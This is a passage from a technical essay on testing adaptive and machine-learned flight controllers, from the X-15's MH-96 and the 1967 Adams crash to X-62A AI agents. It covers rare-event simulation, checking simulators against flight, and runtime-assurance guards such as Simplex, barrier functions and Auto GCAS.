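Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the system's control signal, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability is likely, and $k_{set}$ is the permitted size of the oscillation. The gain falls when $y$ is positive and rises when $y$ is negative.

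Only three gains changed, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and they followed a rule that engineers had written, so this was not machine learning. But the gains changed in flight without any declared update, so the aircraft could respond differently at the same speed and altitude depending on the last few seconds of flight. Systems that learn in service cause testers the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

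Engineers began with computer studies and flew a prototype on an F-101 fighter. They then connected the real electronics to a full-size working mock-up of the X-15's controls, with a computer simulating the aircraft's motion. The mock-up exposed problems the earlier work had missed, because the X-15's linkages had much more slack than the F-101's. During a simulated re-entry, the slack kept the gain at its maximum as the air thickened, until a disturbance took up the slack and the pilot's controls shook. The engineers limited the speed of the servos and made the gain drop faster.

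They also found a weakness but did not fix it. A large command could drive the tail surfaces at their maximum speed, and the surfaces then lagged behind the system's commands. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a large pitch command could leave the pilot with no roll control.

The first seven flights, from December 1961, were acceptance tests. The engineers fixed all known deficiencies before the fifth flight, and the system then met its full specification. Nine pilots flew it 58 more times, reaching altitudes of up to 354,200 feet. NASA made no serious attempt on these flights to map the system's limits, so they were more a service record than a set of test points chosen to find faults.

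Pilots liked the system, especially outside the atmosphere and on re-entry. In the simulator it tolerated large errors in the assumed aerodynamics, including values that made the aircraft unflyable without the system. That result held when the gain was near critical, but in flight the gain usually was not. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's commands pushed it down, and slack let it drift too high. A complete test point would have included the current gain as well as speed and altitude, but the pilot could not simply fly to a chosen gain.

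The adjustment also hid faults from pilots, who noticed one of the ten electronic failures that occurred in 65 flights. Eight had no effect on performance in flight, and only maintenance technicians found them. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because of the same loss of control power the engineers had seen in the simulator.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Michael Adams took off on the system's 65th flight with a new probe in a wingtip pod, which nobody had operated at high altitude before. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the probe's motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported that two malfunction lights had come on, and later that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft.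 Ground controllers kept telling him that he was on course.

They had no display of the aircraft's heading. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, the nose had swung 15 degrees to the right by the time he reached his peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and then swung further. Less than four minutes after launch, he reported a spin while the aircraft was flying at about five times the speed of sound.

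Adams came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a steep dive at 118,000 feet, with a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. The gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but it stayed too high. NASA found that in the two earlier incidents, strong slow signals had saturated the electronics and masked the faster trembling that should have brought the gain down. It attributes the high gain on Adams's flight to saturation as well. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

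Investigators have disagreed about the role of the pilot, Adams. The original accident board concluded that he let the heading drift because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the electrical fault and the people on the ground. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe because they did not class it as critical to flight, and controllers had clear signs of malfunction but did not abort. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. In a related paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) trace his decisions partly to failures in the power supply, controls and instruments. Both the board and Barshi and colleagues blame the MH-96's oscillation for the breakup, but Barshi and colleagues add that the oscillation would probably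 not have started if Adams had switched the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

The 64 earlier flights could not have ruled this out. Because no aircraft was lost in them, they show with 95% confidence that the chance of losing one was at most 4.6% per flight, assuming the next flight resembles the previous ones. A list of test conditions for a control system would have included speed, altitude and angle of attack, but probably not an arcing motor in a wingtip. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew flying with adaptive controls. Engineers continued to work on adaptive control, and NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows from the X-15's.

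### Neural networks on the NF-15B

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put learning networks on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 with canards (small wings ahead of the main ones). The aim was to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 the network learned in real time while the plane flew with failures that the team had introduced through the aircraft's control software.

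A conventional controller calculated the commands, and the network added corrections when the aircraft did not respond as the reference model specified. Slides by Bosworth, a NASA engineer on the project, show only seven adjustable weights in pitch. The rule that updates them multiplies every term by the error between the desired and the actual response. A dead zone makes the rule ignore very small errors, and fixed limits stop the weights from growing too large. The weights therefore kept changing whenever manoeuvring produced an error outside the dead zone, and what the network had learned depended on what the pilot had just flown.

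The team chose two failures that correspond to the two halves of the standard equation for an aircraft near steady flight:

$$\dot{x} = A x + B u .$$

The vector $x$ describes the aircraft's motion and $u$ the positions of its controls. The matrix $A$ determines how the aircraft responds to its own motion, and $B$ determines how strongly each control acts. The engineers simulated a failure in $A$ by changing one multiplier in the software that moves the canards, which made the aircraft less stable. They simulated a failure in $B$ by freezing one of the two stabilators, the moving halves of the tailplane. When the pilot then pulls the nose up, the aircraft also rolls, because only one side of the tail moves.

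Both failures were repeatable, and the team could switch them off. With the frozen stabilator, pilots flew in formation and tracked a target in a 3 g turn, once with the network learning and once without, and rated the handling on a standard scale. The project had promised Congress that it would improve handling by one full level on that scale.

Learning improved the aircraft's stability margins in the reduced-stability case, but results with the frozen stabilator were mixed. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the network generally improved the response in pitch but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive too late and make the motion worse. Because this oscillation involves the pilot, a simulation of the aircraft alone would not reveal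 it.

Switching one feature on and off used flight time efficiently, because a difference that a pilot can feel shows up in a few runs, whereas counting rare failures takes thousands. But real damage may alter $A$ and $B$ together, and in ways that nobody has programmed into the software, so success with two isolated failures does not guarantee success with a torn wing.

### Agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 that software can make handle like other aircraft. Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams reached this stage less than a year after first installing AI agents on the aircraft. They ordered the tests by risk, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose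 runs in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The aircraft had automatic safety trips, and safety pilots on board could also disengage the agent, but they never had to during the dogfights.

Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 4,800 per flight, so the flights clearly did not test one fixed version of the system. The line count is a poor measure of how much behaviour changed, because some edits have no noticeable effect and retraining can change behaviour substantially without changing any code.

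Neither Kohler nor DARPA states whether the agents were frozen during each sortie. They probably were, since the published accounts describe developers training agents in simulation, loading them onto the aircraft and revising them between flights, and none mentions learning in the air. Kohler calls the AI "non-deterministic", but a frozen model can be that too. If the agents were frozen, the X-62A is easier to test than the X-15 or the NF-15B during any one flight, but harder to test across a campaign, because the whole agent can be different the next day.

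The same pattern appears in HAVE REMY, a missile-evasion project that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026. According to The Aviationist, Test Pilot School students defined a scenario at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope, and the company trained an agent for it in hours, using billions of simulated missions. The students then flew more than 100 test points. Engineers corrected the software and loaded new versions onto the aircraft within hours. The outlet notes that the company did not make clear whether the team alternated between flying and revising many times or did each only once. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the test points the final version flew.

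Two further campaigns ran in parallel in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, the agent had to find its target with a real infrared sensor. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 autonomous intercepts of a T-38 trainer in eight flights, but not whether any attempts failed. HAVE HOLIDAYS was mostly about integration. According to Aerospace Testing International, the team added an agent from an outside supplier, tested stricter rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, and installed more computing hardware for the sensors.

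The December 2022 flights differed somewhat from simulation, but DARPA did not say how. Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" for HAVE REMY, but it is assessing its own product and gives no measured difference between simulation and flight. The project tried out software that monitors how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in real flight. The software's readings for each version of the agent would be more informative than Lockheed Martin's claim.

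### What a few dozen flights can establish

These programmes showed that a neural network can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without hitting it. Flights are also good at exposing common problems. If flights are independent, a problem that occurs on one flight in ten has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in 21 flights.

A problem that occurs on one flight in a hundred has only a 19% chance of appearing during the tests. If all 27 HAVE HEAT intercepts succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 10.5% counting each intercept as an independent trial, or 31% counting only the eight flights.

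Flight trials are still useful because they give engineers real measurements for correcting a simulator. The engineers can then use the simulator to run the trials they don't have time to fly.

### How simulation supplies the missing trials

For a frozen network, simulation has an advantage that structural engineers would envy. A simulated wing is an approximation, but the software in the simulator can be the very file that flies, with every parameter identical. Only the aircraft, the sensors, the weather and the other participants need models. (A system that learns in service needs more care, because its copy must start with the parameters and memory that the fielded system has at that moment.)

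A digital twin is a simulation of a particular physical item, which engineers keep up to date with data from that item. A simulator of the X-62A becomes a digital twin if its operators correct it after each flight for the aircraft's measured weight, control response and sensor errors, whereas a general F-16 simulator is not one. Lockheed Martin describes something similar in HAVE REMY, where engineers adjusted the simulation to match the agent's behaviour in flight. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Pentagon's operational test office has asked for wider and standardised use of credible digital twins.

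Even a fast simulator can take a long time to reveal rare failures, because most simulated missions are uneventful. Suppose that an agent keeps a safe distance from its opponent unless three things happen in the same engagement: a late radar return, a gust from behind and a sudden turn by the opponent. If these are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, the agent fails on average once in a million engagements. A tester who simply runs the simulator will need about a million runs to see the first failure, and many more to estimate the failure rate well.

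Importance sampling makes the rare events common and then corrects for having done so. Let $P(x)$ be the natural probability of a set of conditions $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it. After $n$ runs the estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat p = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)} ,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it did not. The ratio is a weight. A failure counts for less if the tester made its conditions more frequent than they are in nature.

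In the example, the tester raises the probability of each of the three events to one half. All three then coincide in one run in eight, and each failure has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or eight in a million. About 100 of 800 runs will fail, so the estimate is $100/800$ times eight in a million, or one in a million, which is the correct probability.

| | Natural probabilities | Raised probabilities |
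|---|---|---|
| Probability of each event | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Failures per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 8 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.000008 |
| Runs for a standard error of about 9% | 114 million | 800 |

The saving depends on the tester knowing which events matter. Suppose there is a fourth event, a sensor that freezes on its last reading, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and is enough by itself to make the agent fail. The true failure probability is then about 11 in a million. If the tester leaves this event at its natural probability, there is a more than 99% chance that it will not occur in any of the 800 runs. The estimate will then again be near one in a million, with the same small standard error, but too low by a factor of about eleven. The method is still unbiased in the statistical sense, because the rare run with a frozen sensor gets an enormous weight and would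 pull the average over many repeated studies up to the right value, but this does not help a tester who does only one study.

Adaptive stress testing is a way to look for the missing event. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an airborne collision-avoidance system. They let a search program control the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors and pilots' responses, and look for the likeliest sequence that ends in a failure. For disturbances $x_1,\dots,x_T$ over $T$ time steps, the program tries to maximise

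$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t) \quad\text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable route to failure scores best. The program uses reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward. It gains reward for a failure and loses some for each unlikely disturbance. It also loses some for ending far from a failure, so near misses guide it towards failures.

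In the example, the search should return the frozen sensor, at 1 in 100,000, rather than the triple coincidence, at 1 in a million. It can do so only if the simulator allows sensors to freeze. The search does not estimate the overall failure rate, since there may be a thousand slightly less likely routes to failure, and a search that finds none may have been a poor search. The tester gets a specific failure to fix, or a better list of events to make more probable in an importance-sampling study.

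Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, combined the two ideas for driverless cars. Their simulated traffic follows probabilities taken from recorded driving, and a trained network controls when another car does something dangerous. The network changes the odds only at the few moments when a crash is possible. If it raised the odds of danger throughout a drive, each run's weight would be a product of thousands of ratios, and the weights would soon become useless because a handful of runs would outweigh all the others. Most moments are uneventful and contribute nothing to the network's training, so Feng and colleagues cut them from the training data and joined up the critical ones.

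They report that this made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster, with no bias in the estimated crash rate. That estimate applies to their modelled traffic, and it is credible to the extent that recorded driving supplies good values for $P$. Air combat has no equivalent record, so nobody knows how often an enemy pilot will turn in suddenly, especially after he has studied the agent. In the three-event example, if each event actually has a probability of 2 in 100, the agent fails eight times as often as estimated, and more runs would not correct the error.

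### Checking the simulator against flight

Critics can fairly object that testers have replaced an untested aircraft with an untested simulator. This objection is stronger for learning systems than for airframes because developers often train an agent in the same simulator that they later use to test it. If the simulator makes hard turns slightly too easy, training may produce an agent that relies on them, and the agent will then score well on the test by using them.

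Dydek and colleagues tried to reconstruct the X-15 accident, and their results show that a simulator can match normal flight well and still be doubtful in a failure. In normal conditions, their simulated aircraft generally strayed from the path of a typical mission by no more than 1% of its peak altitude. They had no recorded flight data from the accident, so they represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated X-15 then drifted about 15 degrees off heading, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. But unlike in the real flight, the planned rocking of the wings did not become excessive, and the aircraft never came out of the spin. Adams, the pilot of the real X-15, recovered from the spin before the fatal oscillation started.

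They then replaced the simulated MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability. The new controller survived the same failure, and they concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it. The simulation supports only the claim that the controller copes with one assumed fault. An intermittent electrical disturbance that knocks out the dampers and disrupts the instruments is a different fault, even if it produces a similar drift.

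Testers answer the objection with paired runs. They fly a test point, record the conditions, reproduce them in the simulator and compare the results. With a learning agent it helps to do this in stages, because small differences can make two runs diverge. Engineers can first feed the recorded control commands into the simulated aircraft and check that it moves as the real one did. They can then feed the recorded sensor data to the network and check that it issues the same commands, which a frozen network without built-in randomness should do almost exactly. After both checks, they let the agent fly the whole simulated engagement. To run the second stage on the MH-96, engineers would also have needed its gains at the start of the recording.

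Pairs can do more than pass or fail a simulator. They can correct it. Let $\ell_i$ be the result of live run $i$ and $s_i$ the result of its simulated twin, for $n$ pairs, and let $s'_1,\dots,s'_N$ be the results of a much larger set of simulations that covers the intended conditions of use. The corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} s'_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - s_i) .$$

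Suppose that testers want the average closest distance between two aircraft in an engagement. The closest distance varies between engagements with a standard deviation of 600 feet, and its average over thousands of simulations is 2,900 feet. In 25 paired runs, the live distance is on average 120 feet shorter than the simulated one, and these differences have a standard deviation of 200 feet. The corrected average is 2,780 feet, with a standard error of $200/\sqrt{25}$, or 40 feet. The testers would need 225 live flights to get that precision without the simulator. The simulator saves 200 flights despite its average error of 120 feet because its error varies less between engagements than the distance itself does. The calculation assumes that the 25 live conditions are a fair sample of those in the simulations, which they won't be if the squadron flies only in good weather.

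Like Freeman and Wach, Seif and colleagues want testers to combine evidence across a whole development programme. They illustrate the idea with software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. They blurred the original video, flew two drones with cameras of different quality, and compared a detector's performance on video-game scenes with its performance on combat footage. In one test most errors fell near the edges of the frame, a pattern that a developer could report to government testers without handing over proprietary data. Their paper is a proposal, and it leaves open the hard problem of how to measure the difference between two models and how that difference affects performance.

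Comparing paired live and simulated flights checks the simulator mainly in ordinary conditions, while rare-event methods use it mostly in extraordinary ones. Twenty-five live flights will almost certainly not include a late radar return, a gust and a sudden turn together, so the 120-foot correction may not apply to that combination. Testers can check the simulator against live flights with each event alone and then with two at a time, at a safe distance, but the combination of all three remains untested in flight.

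Another way is to use a real vehicle and simulate only the hazards. Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. DARPA's early flights on the X-62A similarly used simulated adversaries and weapons. The tyres or wings behave as they really do, and simulated collisions hurt nobody. The sensors are harder to include because a computer has to supply what they would have detected. HAVE HEAT tested the sensors in flights against a real T-38.

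Updating the agent undoes some of this work, because the new agent may fly harder turns or closer passes than the old one did, in conditions where nobody has compared the simulator with flight. The existing pairs of simulated and live trials remain good evidence about the aircraft model, which retraining does not change. Lockheed Martin's engineers could put a revised agent on the aircraft within hours, and a computer can repeat the simulated trials just as quickly, but each new pair also requires a live flight.

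## Guards that act while the system operates

Michael Adams did not switch off the X-15's self-adjusting controls on his last flight. Engineers can automate such a switch through runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted mechanism monitors an untrusted controller in operation and takes over before the system breaks a limit. Engineers then have to prove that this guard always takes over early enough and that its own response is safe, instead of proving that the learned controller always behaves well.

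*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guard's proof assumes nothing about the controller being watched, so engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. Retraining a network voids any proof about its outputs and restarts the count of clean missions, but the guard's proof still holds. It holds even for a system that learns in service, as long as the guard stays fixed.

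### Sha's Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It works in four steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, an example given by Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper.
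2. The monitor works out what state the command would lead to.
3. The switching rule accepts the command if the backup could still recover from that state. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.
4. The backup, a simple controller that engineers have verified, brings the system back to a safe condition.

In Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor accepts every command unless it might lead to instability. It doesn't judge whether a command is good, which is often impossible to tell. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

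Sha's paper also explains why a backup should be simple as well as different. In his model, a program's reliability is $R = e^{-kCt/E}$, where $C$ is its complexity, $E$ the effort spent on it, $t$ the running time and $k$ a constant. Suppose one program built with the whole budget is 90% reliable. If three teams share the budget equally, each program's reliability falls to 73%, and a majority vote among them is right only 82% of the time. If the budget is instead split equally between one complex program and a backup a tenth as complex, their reliabilities are 81% and 98%, and at least one of them works 99.6% of the time. These figures assume that the programs fail independently and, for the backup, that switching is perfect. According to Foo, Sha concedes that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

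The untrusted software and the backup also share a machine, so a learned controller that fills the memory or occupies the processor could disable its own guard. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, and that the backup always runs on time.

### The latest safe moment to switch

A guard must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system within its limits from then on. Waiting until the system reaches a limit is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

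Take a car that approaches a wall at speed $v$ and can brake with a known deceleration $b$. It needs a distance $v^2/2b$ to stop. But some time $\tau$ passes between the moment the sensors measure the car's position and the moment the brakes grip, including any wait for the monitor's next check. In that time the learned controller may still be accelerating, at up to $a$. The car then covers $v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2$ and reaches a speed of $v + a\tau$ before it starts to slow down. The guard must therefore switch no closer to the wall than

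$$d^* = v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b} .$$

If the sensor can overstate the distance by up to $e$ metres, the engineers add $e$ to the switching distance. The table gives the switching distance at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour).

| Assumptions | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Braking at 5 m/s², no delay | 40 m |
| Half-second delay at constant speed | 50 m |
| Half-second delay while accelerating at 2 m/s² | 54 m |
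| The same, with the brakes half as strong on a wet road | 98 m |

If the engineers forget the delay and set the guard to 40 metres, the accelerating car hits the wall at 12 metres per second, even though the monitor, switch and brakes all work as designed. The proof depends on accurate values for $\tau$, $a$ and $b$. The methods built for hardware are useful again here, because braking is a physical quantity that testers can measure at a few test points.

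Designers have to decide when the learned controller gets control back after a switch. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators, so many guards keep the backup controller in charge until the system meets a separate release condition.

### Limiting each command

A Simplex guard intervenes abruptly, switching from full acceleration to full braking. A barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function $h$ of the system's state that is positive inside a region where the system can be kept safe and zero on the region's edge. For the car, ignoring delay, $h = d - v^2/2b$, which is the distance left after an emergency stop that begins at distance $d$.

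The guard permits a command only if

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The safety margin $h$ may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as $h$ does, so $h$ never becomes negative. For a system whose state $x$ obeys $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$ under the command $u$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

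The guard selects the command closest to the learned controller's output among those that satisfy the condition. If gusts or other disturbances act on the system, the condition must hold for every disturbance within a stated bound.

For the car, $\dot h = -v(1+u/b)$, where $u$ is the acceleration. With $\alpha(h)=h$ per second, the condition becomes $u \le b(h/v - 1)$. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, this gives:

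| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s², more than the car can produce |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The condition is useless if the system can reach a state where no available command satisfies it. In this example, full braking always satisfies the condition because it keeps $h$ constant. For a system with many state variables, finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part, and the known methods often produce a safe region much smaller than the real one.

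Once engineers have found a barrier function, they can be much less strict about the controller. The Robotarium, a laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, lets outside users send in their own code to drive a group of small robots. Checking every program beforehand would take far too long, so a barrier-function guard filters the commands and prevents collisions.

When no formula for $h$ is available, the computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre before accepting each command. It checks that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state the system can maintain, such as standing still for a car or circling in clear air for an aeroplane. Engineers add a margin because longer predictions are less accurate and the computer checks only a finite number of points along the path. The backup itself need not be verified, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the system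 follows the last one that the trusted monitor approved.

### A standard for unmanned aircraft

The Simplex design has become the basis of an industry standard, ASTM F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as ASTM's first on runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The standard is meant to let developers use complex functions that they can't verify to existing certification standards. They instead concentrate verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. A second version of the standard allows other ways of filtering commands.

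The standard also covers aircraft with several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. A backup that is sound by itself may still conflict with another. One experimental design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and so might enter forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. Combining the backups in one system can produce a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

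Guards are useful in testing as well as in service. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists runtime assurance among its methods for carrying out tests.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-documented guard in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors human pilots. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It has a single backup manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in that manoeuvre, using navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre.

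In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that this was considered the fourth confirmed save. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which may be an earlier total.

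These numbers are plausible. DefenceTalk reports that Air Force F-16s had 34 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 crashes a year, similar to the rate of four saves in the system's first two years, although the fleet and how it is flown will have changed. A count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, and it can include recoveries that the pilot helped with. Popular Science describes two incidents in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft, though the Air Force credits the system with saving their lives.

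The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The number that still happen depends on how often the guard has to act. At 2.6 emergencies a year, a guard that fails in 2% of them allows about one crash every 20 years. If a learned controller flew 10,000 sorties a year and the guard had to act on one in a hundred, the same failure rate would allow two crashes a year.

### The X-62A's safety trips

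The guard on the X-62A, a system of "safety trips", is decades older than the neural networks that have flown the aircraft. According to The Air Current, the trips date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Test Pilot School left this system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022.

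Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, calls the agents "completely unproven robots", yet says that all of these test flights counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. A guard that doesn't depend on the controller makes this possible, and helps explain how the teams could rewrite so much flight-critical software between sorties. But the final backup is a trained pilot in the cockpit, so the trips' record doesn't carry over to an aircraft with nobody on board.

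The 2026 evidence is more limited because Aerospace Testing International does not report how often the stricter rules in the HAVE HOLIDAYS campaign intervened or whether the aircraft broke any limit. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge from the campaign how reliable the rules are.

### How good the learned controller still has to be

Hobbs and colleagues say that a guard does not replace confidence in the controller it watches. A rough calculation shows how much confidence is still necessary. If the guard's failures are independent of the events that call for it, then

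$$\text{rate of accidents} = \text{rate of emergencies} \times \text{probability that the guard fails in one} .$$

To show directly that a system meets the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. If a guard fails in one emergency in 10,000, the system can meet the target even if the learned controller causes one emergency every 100,000 hours. Testers can show that the controller meets this lower requirement with about 300,000 hours in which the guard never has to act. That is still a lot of testing, and they must start again after each update, but they could do it with a fleet or a good simulator.

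Testers can study the guard separately by staging emergencies. Because retraining the controller does not change the guard, the results still apply to the kinds of emergencies that were staged. However, the retrained controller may get into trouble at speeds or angles that the tests did not cover.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. A sensor that freezes on its last reading can feed wrong data to the learned controller and the monitor at once, and the guard would then fail when it was needed. A strike that weakens the brakes or tears a wing may likewise both cause the emergency and invalidate the performance figures the guard relies on.

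### Hazards that no limit describes

A guard can enforce only limits that engineers can define on something the system measures. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher and flies towards it at a permitted speed and height, it breaks no limit on its motion. Recognising targets is among the most important tasks the military wants learning systems to do, and runtime assurance helps least with it.

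Supporters of runtime guards can partly answer their critics by pointing out that engineers can often limit the consequences of a mistake. Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient give himself painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the device has to be safe whatever he does, and a cap on the hourly dose greatly reduces the risk. The military equivalents are a boundary outside which a weapon can't be released, or an interlock that requires a person's consent. A boundary reduces the number of buses at risk but doesn't protect a bus inside it. Consent helps only if the person has better information than the network or enough time to look properly.

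For some tasks, a computer can check the answer. Sha describes a fast but unverified program that sorts a list. A simple program checks whether the result is in order, and if the result is wrong or late, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead. This works because checking the order is much easier than sorting. But checking whether a vehicle is hostile is about as hard as identifying it, so evidence that target recognition works still has to come from testing.

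### False alarms

A guard that acts too early interrupts the mission, and its users may switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots disable Auto GCAS. Its developers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

The developers also measured how early the system could act without being a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers decided that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. In the 2016 dive, 1.5 seconds equalled about 1,350 feet. Pilots can also select a mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

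A guard may reduce a learned controller's performance more than a human operator's, although a human may switch off a guard that annoys them and a learned controller won't. According to Foo's slides, the simple backup can generally stabilise the system over a wider range than the high-performance controller can, so the guard will not restrict the high-performance controller. That seems doubtful for an agent trained to win dogfights, which may do best in extreme conditions that a simple backup can't handle.

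Engineers can reduce the performance lost to a guard in several ways. A barrier-function guard changes each command as little as it can. Better measurement also helps. In the wall example, a guard that always assumes a wet road stops a car on a dry one at least 44 metres too early, and a reliable sensor for wet roads would remove most of that distance. Developers can also train the agent with the guard in place, a practice called shielding, so that it learns to work within the limits. Researchers are still studying how best to do this. An agent that the guard always rescues may learn to rely on it, which would increase the number of emergencies.

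### What the monitor can measure

The wall example assumed that the guard had an accurate measurement of its distance from the wall. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the proof again depends on a learned component, with all the same testing difficulties.

The best remedy is to give the monitor simpler sensors of its own. Auto GCAS needs no image recognition because it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map. This works for hills but not for a parked lorry or another aircraft that transmits no signal. If the monitor must use learned perception, engineers can add a margin for its error, as with $e$ in the wall example. But a margin requires a bound on the error, and a network that is usually accurate to within a metre but occasionally fails to detect the wall has no useful bound.

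Conventional sensors fail as well. Cousot (2009) quotes an account of an airliner on which a faulty unit sent wildly wrong values for the angle of attack. The flight control computers responded by pushing the nose down, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew recovered it. Engineers therefore add checks that each component is still sending data and that its values are reasonable.

The right response to a failed check depends on who is flying. Auto GCAS stops intervening if a system it relies on has failed, which is sensible when a qualified pilot, who is nearly always conscious, is flying the aircraft. On a drone, the same rule would leave an unproven network in sole control just after something had broken. A guard for a learned controller should probably switch to the backup as soon as it can no longer rely on its sensors, provided that the backup can fly without them.

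## What systems in service show about drift

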